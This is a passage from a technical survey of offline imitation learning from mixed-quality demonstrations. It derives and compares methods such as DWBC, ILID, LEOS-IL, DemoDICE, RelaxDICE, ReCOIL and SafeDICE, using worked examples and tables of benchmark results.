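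Because the classifier takes the policy's log-probability as an input, once trained it can also score other policies on the good set without running them. In tests on three tasks, with nine policies each, its scores put almost every pair of policies in the same order as their true returns. This could help a practitioner choose between policies without a simulator.

### Memorising the only good run

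With one labelled trajectory, the classifier has about 1,000 positive examples, all from the same run. It can reach a very low loss by recognising that run instead of learning what expert runs have in common. An equally good run in the pool that starts in a slightly different pose then gets a score near zero. If this happens to all the hidden good runs, weighted cloning reduces to cloning the one labelled run.

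Li and colleagues prove that weighting cannot beat cloning the expert data alone unless the classifier is smooth, meaning that it gives similar scores to similar pairs. Their method weights records by an estimated density ratio, without DWBC's correction. It did best in both of their tests on walking robots, one with a learner's training history and one with noisy expert runs, while DWBC did well in only one.

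The positive-unlabelled correction makes overfitting worse in one respect. Its last term is negative and has no lower limit, so a classifier that outputs nearly 1 for every labelled pair can push the loss toward minus infinity without learning anything about the pool. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard corrections fail badly with models flexible enough to overfit. DWBC's clipping limits the damage to the weights. Garg and colleagues instead propose dropping the unlabelled examples that look most positive from each round of training. If a tenth of the pool is good, each round leaves out the tenth that the classifier scores highest, so the classifier is no longer trained to memorise those examples as bad.

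When the pool is very large, the severe imbalance between expert and other data also tends to bias the classifier's decision boundary and make the weights unreliable, according to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026). The paper adds a regularisation term to the classifier's objective to counter this.

### Why the good share is hard to find

Both the correction in DWBC and the remedy of Garg and colleagues need a value for $\eta$. More data does not necessarily supply one. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and $\eta$, we can move some of the good behaviour into the bad component and get exactly the same pool:

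$$d_U = (\eta-\gamma)\,d_G + (1-\eta+\gamma)\,d_B', \qquad d_B' = \frac{\gamma\, d_G + (1-\eta)\,d_B}{1-\eta+\gamma}.$$

The good set looks the same under both descriptions, and so does the pool. In the three-action example, these two datasets are consistent with any good share from 0 to 6.6%. The upper limit is 0.0395/0.60, because a larger share would require more records of the first action than the pool contains. The true share, 5%, is in this range, but the data can't distinguish it from the other values.

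An additional assumption can determine the share of good data. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes the usual one, irreducibility, which means that the bad behaviour is not a mixture containing some of the good. The good share is then the largest value the data allow. In the example, this would give 6.6%, which is too high because bad runs take the first action 1% of the time.

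Even under irreducibility, estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly. Garg and colleagues get a faster rate by assuming that some range of high classifier scores contains only good examples. If 40% of a held-out good set and 2% of the pool score above a threshold in that range, good examples make up 0.02/0.40, or 5%, of the pool. Their method chooses the threshold that gives the smallest ratio, with an allowance for sampling error.

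This assumption is plausible when the bad runs consist of random actions, which almost never produce a steady gait. It is much less plausible when they come from a reckless driver who stops at most red lights and keeps to the lane. This driver does nearly everything a careful driver does, so the estimate would be too high.

Plain density ratios don't need $\eta$, which is a good reason to prefer them to DWBC's weights, but they still need a classifier that generalises from the good set.

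### Judging an action by where it leads

Exact ratios give zero weight to anything good demonstrators never do, which sometimes discards useful data. For example, an expert driver may never miss a turn, so the good set contains no examples of getting back on the route after missing one. A learner that makes small errors will need such examples, and the pool may contain many.

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) criticises weighting by expert-likeness because it gives little weight to useful records outside the expert's distribution. Its method instead trains a classifier to judge whether a recorded action is better than what the current policy would do, so these records keep a large weight.

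Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, look at what happens after the action. Their hypothesis is that, in a state the expert never visited, an action that leads back to a known expert state is better than a random one. Their method, ILID, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on states alone, leaving out the actions, to recognise states that resemble those in the good set.
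2. Find such states in the pool, and collect the 20 state-action pairs that came before each one.
3. Clone these collected actions, but only in states that don't resemble the expert's. Elsewhere, clone with density-ratio weights.

The restriction in the third step prevents conflicts, which can arise when two actions both lead from one expert state to another but the expert would take only one. When Yue and colleagues removed the restriction, training became unstable and ineffective.

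They also prove a bound for an idealised version in which the expert is optimal, actions have certain outcomes and the additional data leads from new starting states straight to the expert's. With enough such data, the imitation gap is at most of the order of $(1+\delta)\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/N_G}$. Under the same conditions, the bound for cloning the expert runs alone is $|\mathcal S|H/N_G$. The task length $H$ no longer appears directly, because a policy that returns to familiar states stops accumulating errors. The improvement depends on $\delta$, the largest difference in the expert's return between starting states, which can grow with $H$.

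ILID scored highest on 20 of the 21 tasks tested. The table gives average scores, with a separate column for the density-ratio method of Li and colleagues.

| Tasks | Labelled runs | DWBC | Density ratios | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (4) | 1 | 37 | 38 | 56 |
| Mazes (3) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 59 |
| Hand (4) | 10 | 13 | 9 | 45 |
| Kitchen (3) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Control from camera images (7) | 25 | 22 | 24 | 52 |

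The exception was Hopper, where both rival methods beat ILID. The largest gains came in the mazes, where a robot can reach the goal by combining pieces of different runs. Collecting actions from further back also helped. On HalfCheetah with camera images, the score rose from 25 with one earlier action to 42 with 20, and collecting more than 20 didn't improve it.

The ILID experiments show that bad runs can contain useful actions, while those on DWBC test whether a method can find good runs among bad ones. For the walking robots, ILID's pool consisted of 1,000 random runs and no hidden expert ones, so a method that picks out expert-like records had almost nothing to find.

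ILID needs the pool to overlap with the expert's states, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes only an expert can reach those states. The criterion also looks unsafe when the pool contains rule-breaking. A car that runs a red light is soon back in ordinary traffic, so if the good set has no examples of driving through that junction, ILID could select the violation as a way of returning to expert states.

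### Learning without any labelled runs

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to do without a good set. Their method, LEOS-IL, uses the identity of the person or machine behind each recording instead. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ produces data from the mixture

$$d_i = \eta_i\, d_G + (1-\eta_i)\, d_B,$$

where only the good share $\eta_i$ differs between demonstrators. A classifier learns to predict who produced each state-action pair. Suppose two drivers supply equal amounts of data, one with a good share of 15% and the other with 5%. A good record comes from the first driver with probability 0.15/0.20, or 75%, and a bad one with probability 0.85/1.80, or 47%. If we know the two shares, we can therefore convert the classifier's prediction of the driver into a probability that the record is good.

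The shares are unknown, so LEOS-IL starts from random guesses and alternates between training the scoring model with the current shares and re-estimating each share as the fraction of that demonstrator's records that score above one half. If the shares end up nearly equal, it starts again with new guesses. Even a successful run can mistake the good group for the bad one, because the data do not show which group is good. An expert checks five records to settle this, though one turned out to be enough.

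The policy then learns online, by trial in the simulator, with the scores as its reward. This differs greatly from offline imitation. As the policy trains, the scoring model learns to score the policy's own attempts as bad, and the method relabels the highest-scoring recorded pairs as good.

Pan and colleagues tested this with six demonstrators, who each supplied 5,000 pairs, of which 5% to 15% were good. The table shows the average returns, alongside those of an online imitation method that received only the good records.

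| Robot | Cloning everything | LEOS-IL | Imitation from good records only | Policy behind the good records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 7,335 | 9,194 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 195 | 244 | 340 |
| Walker | 437 | 2,962 | 3,533 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL did far better than cloning. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker, it got 79% to 84% of the return that imitation achieved with perfect labels, and on Ant it did slightly better than that. But much of the sorting of good records from bad happened during the online stage. After the offline stage, only 43% of the records it accepted as good were good for Walker, and 52% for Ant. Online training raised these figures to 92% and 98%. When Pan and colleagues switched off the relabelling, the return on Ant fell to 3,316. Offline scoring was almost perfect only when the demonstrators' shares of good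 records varied widely, from 10% to 90%.

The method also requires an estimate of the share of records to relabel as good, and the experiments used the true average of 10%. On Ant, relabelling 15% lowered the return from 5,932 to 3,663, and relabelling 20% lowered it to 1,757. Relabelling only 5% did almost no harm, so a low estimate would be safer than a high one.

LEOS-IL replaces the labels mainly with the assumption that all demonstrators share the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, and differ only in how much they show of each. The experiments guarantee this because every record comes from one of two policies, an early and a final version of the same learner. Real drivers have their own routes, cars and bad habits, so a classifier could identify a driver from the streets in the recording, and LEOS-IL could treat a difference in neighbourhood as a difference in skill.

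## Matching how often the expert visits each situation

ILID accounts for an action's consequences with a fixed rule, collecting the 20 steps before each expert-like state. Occupancy matching instead builds those consequences into the objective. It searches for the policy whose occupancy distribution is closest to that of good behaviour, so it judges an action by the states it leads to as well as by its resemblance to good actions. *DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to a small good set and a pool of unknown quality. Several later methods try to repair a weakness in its objective.

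### The Bellman flow constraint

The flow constraint rules out occupancy distributions that no policy could produce. It requires, for every state $s$, that

$$d(s) = \gamma\sum_{x,b} d(x,b)\,P(s\mid x,b) \;+\; (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the total of $d(s,a)$ over all actions, $P(s\mid x,b)$ is the probability that action $b$ in state $x$ leads to $s$, and $p_0(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$. The left side is how often the policy is in $s$. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, which are to arrive from a previous state or to start in $s$.

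*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) cites an older theorem that any $d$ satisfying these equations is the occupancy distribution of the policy $\pi(a\mid s) = d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$. A learner can therefore look for the best distribution first, then compute the policy from it.

### The DemoDICE objective

DemoDICE solves

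$$\min_d\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_G) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U) \quad\text{subject to the flow constraint.}$$

The first term makes the policy imitate the expert. The second penalises it for departing from the pool, which here includes the good set, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kim and colleagues add the penalty because expert demonstrations cover only a small fraction of the possible states and actions. A policy that relies on them alone easily drifts into situations they don't contain, which makes training very unstable. The pool covers many more situations and records what happened next in each.

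Neither term is directly usable offline, because both are averages over the policy's own visits, and the learner can't run the policy. The solution is to rewrite the problem until only averages over recorded data remain. First, multiplying and dividing by $d_U$ inside the logarithm gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_G) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U) - \mathbb{E}_d[r(s,a)], \qquad r(s,a) = \log\frac{d_G(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}.$$

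The learner must therefore maximise $\mathbb{E}_d[r] - (1+\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U)$. This has the form of offline reinforcement learning, with a made-up reward $r$ supplied by a discriminator. The reward is positive where good behaviour visits a pair more often than the pool does.

Next, give each state's constraint a Lagrange multiplier $\nu(s)$, which acts as a price for violating it. Collecting terms gives

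$$\max_d \min_\nu\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_d[A_\nu(s,a)] - (1+\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U),$$

$$A_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s).$$

If $d$ violates a constraint, some choice of $\nu$ makes the expression as low as we like, so only distributions that satisfy the constraints can be optimal. The multipliers act like a value function. $A_\nu$ is high for an action that looks like the expert's now or leads to a state from which expert-like behaviour can follow.

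Now fix $\nu$ and look for the best $d$. Write $w = d/d_U$ for the ratio of the policy's visits to the pool's. Each pair contributes $d_U\,\big(wA_\nu - (1+\lambda)\,w\log w\big)$, and setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{A_\nu(s,a)}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

These are the correction weights, from which the whole family takes its name, DICE, for distribution correction estimation. Inserting them leaves a problem in $\nu$ alone, which Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, write as

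$$\min_\nu\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)] + (1+\lambda)\log \mathbb{E}_{d_U}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A_\nu(s,a)}{1+\lambda}\right)\right].$$

Both averages are now over recorded data. After training $\nu$, the learner computes $w$ for every record in the pool and finishes with weighted cloning.

Each record shows only one next state, so the remaining approximation is to use $\nu$ of that state in place of the average over possible next states. Yu and colleagues note that this biases the result when outcomes are random, because of the exponential. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with $\nu = 2$ or one with $\nu = -2$, and ignore the other terms. Its weight should be $e^0 = 1$, but the approximation gives it an average weight of $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2$, about 3.8. Like weighting runs by their return, this favours actions that happened to turn out well. It did little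 visible harm in the simulators, where outcomes are nearly certain.

### Why the problem has to be convex

The original problem fixes $d$ first and then chooses the $\nu$ that is worst for it. The derivation reversed this order because the best $d$ has a formula only when $\nu$ is fixed first. Reversing the order of a maximum and a minimum can change the answer, in which case the weights could describe a distribution that violates the flow constraint.

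This cannot happen if the problem is convex in $d$ and some possible distribution gives every pair a positive probability. The problem is convex because both KL divergences are convex in $d$ and the flow constraint is linear. Such a distribution exists if every state is reachable. The objective is generally not convex in the policy $\pi$, which is the reason for working with occupancy distributions.

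Without a formula for the best $d$, the learner would have to train two models against each other. Yu and colleagues describe such nested training as usually unstable, and Kim and colleagues say the main advantage of their method is avoiding it. The argument depends on both divergences having a plus sign. Hoang and colleagues point out that an objective may not be convex if it also rewards increasing a divergence.

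### What the multipliers add to density ratios

If $\lambda = 0$ and all the ratios are exact, the best $d$ is $d_G$, which already satisfies the flow constraint. The weights are then $d_G/d_U$, the same as in the previous section.

It matters when the classifier's ratios are wrong or uninformative. Suppose a driver has missed a turn and is now on a street that good drivers never use. The classifier might give turning back and driving on the same very low score, in which case plain density ratios would weight them equally. But if turning back leads to a state whose $\nu$ is higher by 3, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ its weight is $\exp(0.99\times 3/1.05)$, or about 17, times that of driving on.

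### The pull of a bad pool

To see what the second term does, leave out the multipliers, so that $A_\nu = r$. Then $w \propto (d_G/d_U)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$, and multiplying by $d_U$ gives

$$d(s,a) \;\propto\; d_G(s,a)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\; d_U(s,a)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}.$$

This is a geometric average of good behaviour and the pool. The formula is exact in the three-action example because, with a single state, the flow constraint only requires the probabilities to sum to 1.

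| Action | Good policy | Clone of the pool | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With equal weights, the policy takes the first action less than half as often as good behaviour does, and the third about twelve times as often. The second action gains because a geometric average is small wherever either factor is small, and only the second action is common in both distributions. This happens even with perfect ratios and unlimited data.

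The bias depends on how much of the pool is good. If 90% of it were good, equal weights would give 0.58, 0.40 and 0.03, which is close to the good policy. Kim and colleagues tested DemoDICE on pools like this. Yu and colleagues report that even the hardest mixture in those tests could contain more than ten expert steps for every random one, as it did for Walker.

A very small $\lambda$ removes most of the bias, and Kim and colleagues recommend 0.05. But the second term also protects against classifier errors. If the classifier mistakenly outputs a ratio of 999, $\lambda = 1$ shrinks the weight to about 32, while $\lambda = 0.05$ leaves it at about 720. Yu and colleagues add that theoretical work on offline reinforcement learning associates weaker regularisation with a need for more data and a higher remaining error.

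### Matching states without the actions

*Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced SMODICE, which drops the extra penalty and needs only states from the expert. It can therefore learn from a video, or from an expert with a different body. In a small grid world, the expert could move diagonally but the learner could move only horizontally and vertically. SMODICE still found the best policy for the learner, using data from an agent that moved at random.

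The method minimises an upper bound on the divergence between the states that the policy and the expert visit:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d(s)\,\|\,d_G(s)\big) \;\le\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\!\left[\log\frac{d_G(s)}{d_U(s)}\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d(s,a)\,\|\,d_U(s,a)\big).$$

The rest of the derivation is the same, with a reward that depends only on the state. The derivation assumes coverage, meaning that the pool contains every state the expert visits, because otherwise the ratio's denominator would be zero for some states. Ma and colleagues train the discriminator, value function and policy one after another, which they find more stable than alternating between them.

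Leaving out the actions is a weakness when the pool is bad. Without the flow constraint, the solution would be $d_G(s)\,\pi_U(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_U$ is the clone of the pool. It would visit the expert's states but act there as the pool does. Only the constraint favours the expert's actions, because those actions lead to the expert's states. In the ten-step task where right and wrong actions lead to the same next state, the reward is zero everywhere, so SMODICE learns the plain clone, which succeeds less than one time in a million. In the version with separate branches, the reward favours the right path.

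### Penalising only large ratios

RelaxDICE, the method of Yu and colleagues, keeps DemoDICE's imitation term but changes the penalty. They argue that the learner needs a limit on how far the policy's visits can exceed those recorded in the pool, but has no reason to prefer the pool's own proportions. RelaxDICE therefore applies no penalty as long as $d/d_U$ stays below a cap $B$ everywhere.

The KL divergence is the average of $u\log u$ over the pool, where $u = d/d_U$. RelaxDICE replaces this curve below a cap $B$ with a straight line that crosses zero at $u = 1$. Since the ratios average 1 over the pool, a policy whose ratios all stay below the cap has an average penalty of zero. In the three-action example, the largest ratio for good behaviour is 15.2, so RelaxDICE with a cap of at least 15.2 recovers the good policy exactly for any $\lambda$.

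The problem stays convex, and there is still a formula for the weights. Records below the cap get weights proportional to $\exp(A_\nu)$, and only those above it get the dampened $\exp(A_\nu/(1+\lambda))$. The method sets the cap $B$ to a running average of the classifier's largest ratios, so the user doesn't have to choose it. However, an overconfident classifier would raise the cap so high that the penalty disappeared. A second version, RelaxDICE-DRC, first reweights the pool by the estimated density ratio and measures departures from the corrected pool. The user has to tune its cap.

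Yu and colleagues tested both on the four walking robots, with one expert run as the good set and far worse pools than in the original DemoDICE tests. These are the average normalised scores:

| Expert steps per 100 random steps | Cloning the pool | Cloning with density ratios | DemoDICE | RelaxDICE | RelaxDICE-DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 17 | 77 | 80 | 82 |
| 15 | 15 | 14 | 54 | 65 | 65 |
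| 10 | 11 | 11 | 34 | 43 | 49 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 37 |

RelaxDICE beat DemoDICE in 20 of 22 settings, which include six with a simulated hand, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. At the lowest expert share, the whole advantage of plain RelaxDICE comes from Ant, where DemoDICE scored −5 with a confidence interval of ±41. On the other three robots, DemoDICE averaged 28 and RelaxDICE 26.

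A test of the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, supports the theory more clearly. When Yu and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.5 on HalfCheetah and Walker, DemoDICE's scores dropped significantly, as the geometric average predicts, while RelaxDICE's stayed roughly constant. That stability would help a practitioner who has no simulator for tuning $\lambda$.

The results in the density-ratio column are surprising because cloning with these weights did no better than plain cloning, although DemoDICE starts from the same kind of ratio and scored up to four times as high. The multipliers seem to account for most of that gap. But Li and colleagues got good results from density ratios with a smooth classifier, so the comparison may partly reflect how well each study trained its baseline.

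### Matching two mixtures

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) traces the failures of earlier methods to the coverage assumption and the discriminator. If the pool contains little expert behaviour, $d_U$ is tiny where $d_G$ is large. The ratio of the two is then hard to estimate, and errors in the reward accumulate as they spread from state to state through the value function.

Their method, ReCOIL, avoids the ratio by adding the same pool data to both sides of the comparison. It minimises the divergence between

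$$\beta\, d + (1-\beta)\, d_U \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta\, d_G + (1-\beta)\, d_U,$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The two mixtures are equal only if $d = d_G$, however bad the pool is. In the three-action example with $\beta = 0.5$, the target mixture is 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29, and only the good policy produces it. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) had already used such mixtures to add more varied data without changing the best policy.

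With another common divergence, the $\chi^2$ divergence, the dual problem becomes roughly

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_U,\,a\sim\pi}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[Q]\Big) + \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\Big[\big(\gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s')) - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

$Q$ is a score for state-action pairs, and the last average is over the target mixture. Training raises the scores of the expert's pairs and lowers the scores of the actions the current policy would take in the pool's states. The squared term ties each pair's score to the score of what comes next, so an action that leads back to the expert's path also scores well. Weighted cloning then turns the scores into a policy. None of these steps uses a density ratio. In practice, the scores of expert pairs can grow without limit, so Sikchi and colleagues pull them toward a fixed maximum.

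ReCOIL still needs relevant data. Its performance guarantee compares it only with policies that spend nearly all their time on pairs found in the pool or the good set.

### When the expert runs became few

In 2023, Sikchi and colleagues compared ReCOIL with SMODICE and other methods on the walking robots. Each method had one labelled expert run and a pool of a million random steps mixed with either 200 or 30 unlabelled expert runs, so expert data made up about 17% or 3% of the pool.

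| Robot | Expert | SMODICE, 200 runs | ReCOIL, 200 runs | SMODICE, 30 runs | ReCOIL, 30 runs | Cloning the pool, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111 | 102 | 108 | 60 | 98 | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 89 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 77 | 2 |
| Walker | 107 | 106 | 102 | 107 | 83 | 1 |
| Ant | 131 | 127 | 127 | −6 | 67 | 35 |

With 200 expert runs, the two methods performed equally well. With 30, SMODICE failed completely on HalfCheetah and Ant, while ReCOIL's score fell only a little on HalfCheetah and by about half on Ant. SMODICE still matched the expert and beat ReCOIL on Walker, so it doesn't always fail when the share of good data is small. Sikchi and colleagues didn't run DemoDICE, because Ma and colleagues had already found SMODICE to be better. Its scores in Yu and colleagues' tests were also lowest on Ant and HalfCheetah when expert data was scarcest.

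Better runs in the pool did not always improve results. When medium runs replaced the random ones and all 200 expert runs remained, SMODICE's score on Walker fell from 106 to 3, while cloning the same pool scored 73 and ReCOIL scored 109. Medium runs pass through many of the states that experts visit, so a reward based only on states may not distinguish medium runs from expert ones well enough.

When the data pooled expert runs with runs of a cloned policy, ReCOIL averaged 90 on the simulated hand, while cloning averaged 10 and SMODICE about zero. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the discriminator overfits there because the states have so many dimensions. However, they chose one of ReCOIL's settings separately for each environment, which is difficult without a simulator.

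Later work accepts much of this diagnosis. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* faults earlier methods for either assuming coverage or adding a penalty that pulls the policy toward the pool. It also matches mixtures, and it adds tests on real maritime navigation data. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, use no density ratios. They train a generative model on short stretches of the pool's trajectories and reward each stretch for being close to the expert's in the model's internal representation. Unlike a density ratio, this distance stays finite and informative even where the pool contains almost nothing like the expert.

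### No place for a run known to be bad

The objectives of DemoDICE, SMODICE, RelaxDICE and ReCOIL contain only $d_G$ and $d_U$, so if somebody has also labelled some runs as bad, the user can only discard these runs or add them to the pool. Hoang and colleagues also say that DemoDICE, SMODICE and ReCOIL cannot avoid undesirable demonstrations.

For DemoDICE, adding the labelled bad runs to the pool is worse than discarding them. In the three-action example, adding as many labelled bad records as the pool already holds halves the share of good records to 2.5%. With equal weights, the probability of the first action then falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and the probability of the third rises from 0.12 to 0.13. ReCOIL's ideal solution stays the same, as does RelaxDICE's if its cap is high enough, but labelling the runs as bad helps neither method.

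## Subtracting the bad behaviour from the pool

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, learns from a bad set and a pool, without a good set. A company could use it with a folder of accident recordings and its unlabelled driving logs. SafeDICE works out what the good behaviour in the pool must look like and imitates it. Jang and colleagues considered it very unstable to train a policy by pushing its occupancy distribution as far from the bad set's as possible, because the KL divergence between the two has no upper limit.

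It starts from the mixture equation, $d_U = \eta\, d_G + (1-\eta)\, d_B$, and solves it for the unknown part:

$$d_G = \frac{d_U - (1-\eta)\, d_B}{\eta}.$$

In the three-action example, the pool takes the second action with probability 0.39. Bad runs account for 0.95 × 0.39, or 0.3705, which leaves 0.0195 for good runs. Dividing that by the good runs' 5% share gives 0.39. The same steps give 0.60 for the first action and 0.01 for the third. All three match the good policy's probabilities exactly.

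The second action keeps its full probability even though it is common in bad runs. This helps when each label applies to a whole trip, because exact subtraction doesn't teach the policy to avoid the ordinary driving in a bad trip.

### From a classifier to a policy

SafeDICE trains a discriminator to tell the bad set from the pool. With $c$ high for pairs that look bad, the ideal output gives $d_B/d_U = c/(1-c)$. Dividing the subtraction formula by $d_U$ then gives

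$$\frac{d_G}{d_U} = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(1 - (1-\eta)\,\frac{c}{1-c}\right).$$

DemoDICE estimates this same ratio by comparing a good set with the pool. SafeDICE uses the ratio's logarithm as the reward, and the rest of its derivation is DemoDICE's with $\lambda = 0$, so no extra penalty pulls the policy toward the pool. In a test by Jang and colleagues on a walking robot, removing either the flow constraint or the labelled bad runs made the results worse.

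### Choosing how much to subtract

The formula needs the bad share, $1-\eta$. If the value is too small, bad behaviour remains in the target. If it is too large, the bracket becomes negative for some pairs and has no logarithm. Tuning it by trial would require running unsafe policies, so SafeDICE estimates it from the data. Dividing the mixture equation by $d_B$ gives

$$\frac{d_U}{d_B} = (1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{d_G}{d_B}.$$

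The last term cannot be negative, so the ratio is never below the bad share, and it equals the bad share wherever good behaviour never goes. SafeDICE therefore uses the smallest ratio it finds in the pool:

$$1-\hat\eta = \min_{(s,a)\in \text{pool}} \left(\frac{1}{c(s,a)} - 1\right).$$

In practice it subtracts a further 0.00001 to keep the logarithm finite. *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024) uses the same relation to estimate the share of a labelled class in ordinary classification.

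In the three-action example, the third action has the smallest ratio, 0.5705/0.60, or 0.951, which is close to the true bad share of 0.95. With exact ratios, the rule never underestimates the bad share, so any error makes it subtract slightly too much. If good behaviour takes the most telltale bad action at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rate at which bad behaviour does, the recovered distribution differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. (Jang and colleagues give the slightly smaller bound $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, but their proof contains a sign error.) Here $\varepsilon$ is 1/60, and the actual difference is 0.01.

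This is the irreducibility assumption with good and bad swapped. SafeDICE requires that bad drivers do something good drivers never do, such as running a red light. For safety problems, this is much more plausible than the original assumption.

The weak point of the rule is that it takes a minimum over the whole pool, so a single wrong output can determine the result. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.6 for one odd record. The estimated bad share is then 0.67, and most of the bad behaviour stays in the target:

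| Action | Good policy | Clone of the pool | SafeDICE's rule, exact ratios | SafeDICE's rule, one output of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

The classifier can also fail in the opposite direction. If it memorises the bad set, it may output less than 0.5 for every record in the pool, which implies a bad share above 100%. *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* caps its estimate at 100%, but a cap wouldn't help SafeDICE, because a bad share of 100% leaves nothing to imitate. Seo and colleagues chose to use only the ranking of pairs instead of inverting the same identity.

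On the walking robot, though, the estimated share gave better results than any of nine fixed values between 0 and 0.8. So the rule can work with a real classifier, at least on that task.

### Why a mostly bad pool is the hard case

Subtraction is least reliable when the good share is small, because the good behaviour is then estimated from a small difference between two large and nearly equal quantities. The formula multiplies any error in $d_B$ by $(1-\eta)/\eta$. This factor is 1 when half the pool is good, 4 when 20% is good, and 19 when 5% is good.

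Suppose the learner knows the true share of good runs in the three-action example but estimates that bad runs take the second action with probability 0.40 instead of 0.39. The recovered probability is then $(0.39 - 0.95\times 0.40)/0.05$, or 0.20, about half the correct value. Overestimating the third action's probability in bad runs by the same amount would give a recovered probability of −0.18.

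Errors of this size are realistic. Even if all 10,000 records from ten labelled runs of 1,000 steps were independent, the estimate of 0.39 would have a standard error of about 0.005. Subtraction increases that error to 0.09 when the good share is 5%. The real uncertainty is larger because successive steps of a run resemble each other.

Using a discriminator doesn't avoid the problem. When 95% of the pool is bad, the bad set and the pool look almost the same, so even a perfect discriminator outputs at most 0.513. It gives 0.500 to the second action and 0.513 to the third, and SafeDICE has to use this small difference to give one action 57 times the weight of the other. If half the pool were good, the outputs would be 0.50 and 0.66, and a small error would matter much less.

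Adding more unlabelled recordings helps only partly, because the bad set stays the same size. DemoDICE and similar methods also have trouble with such pools, but they are given examples of good behaviour and do not have to find it by subtraction.

### Lower costs on five tasks

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks. Three involved swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot walk, and making a four-legged robot walk, all with limits on position or joint speed. In the other two, Goal and Button, a small robot had to reach targets or press buttons while avoiding hazards. For each task, they trained one policy that took these constraints into account and one that ignored them. The pool contained runs from both policies, and the bad set contained runs from the second.

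The table shows the average cost per run. Lower is better, and the cost of the good runs is what perfect imitation would achieve.

| Task | Labelled bad runs | Runs in the pool | Good runs | Cloning the pool | Adapted DWBC | SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 80 | 5,000 | 72 | 184 | 190 | 155 |
| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 56 | 152 | 106 | 69 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 97 | 178 | 167 | 148 |
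| Goal | 50 | 2,000 | 14 | 51 | 48 | 39 |
| Button | 50 | 2,000 | 12 | 98 | 96 | 71 |

The adapted DWBC trains its classifier on the bad set and gives low weight to records that resemble that set. SafeDICE had a lower cost than DWBC on every task, and it also beat two other methods that use the bad set. One learns a reward by assuming that every run in the pool is better than every labelled bad run. The other, based on a language-model method called DExperts, makes the pool's actions more probable and the bad set's actions less probable. Jang and colleagues gave DWBC and DExperts an advantage by reporting the best of eight settings for each.

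SafeDICE's return stayed within about two points of the clone's on a scale of 100, except in Button, where it got 71 to the clone's 89. SafeDICE scored lower there because it successfully imitated the safe policy, which earned less than half the reward of the unsafe one.

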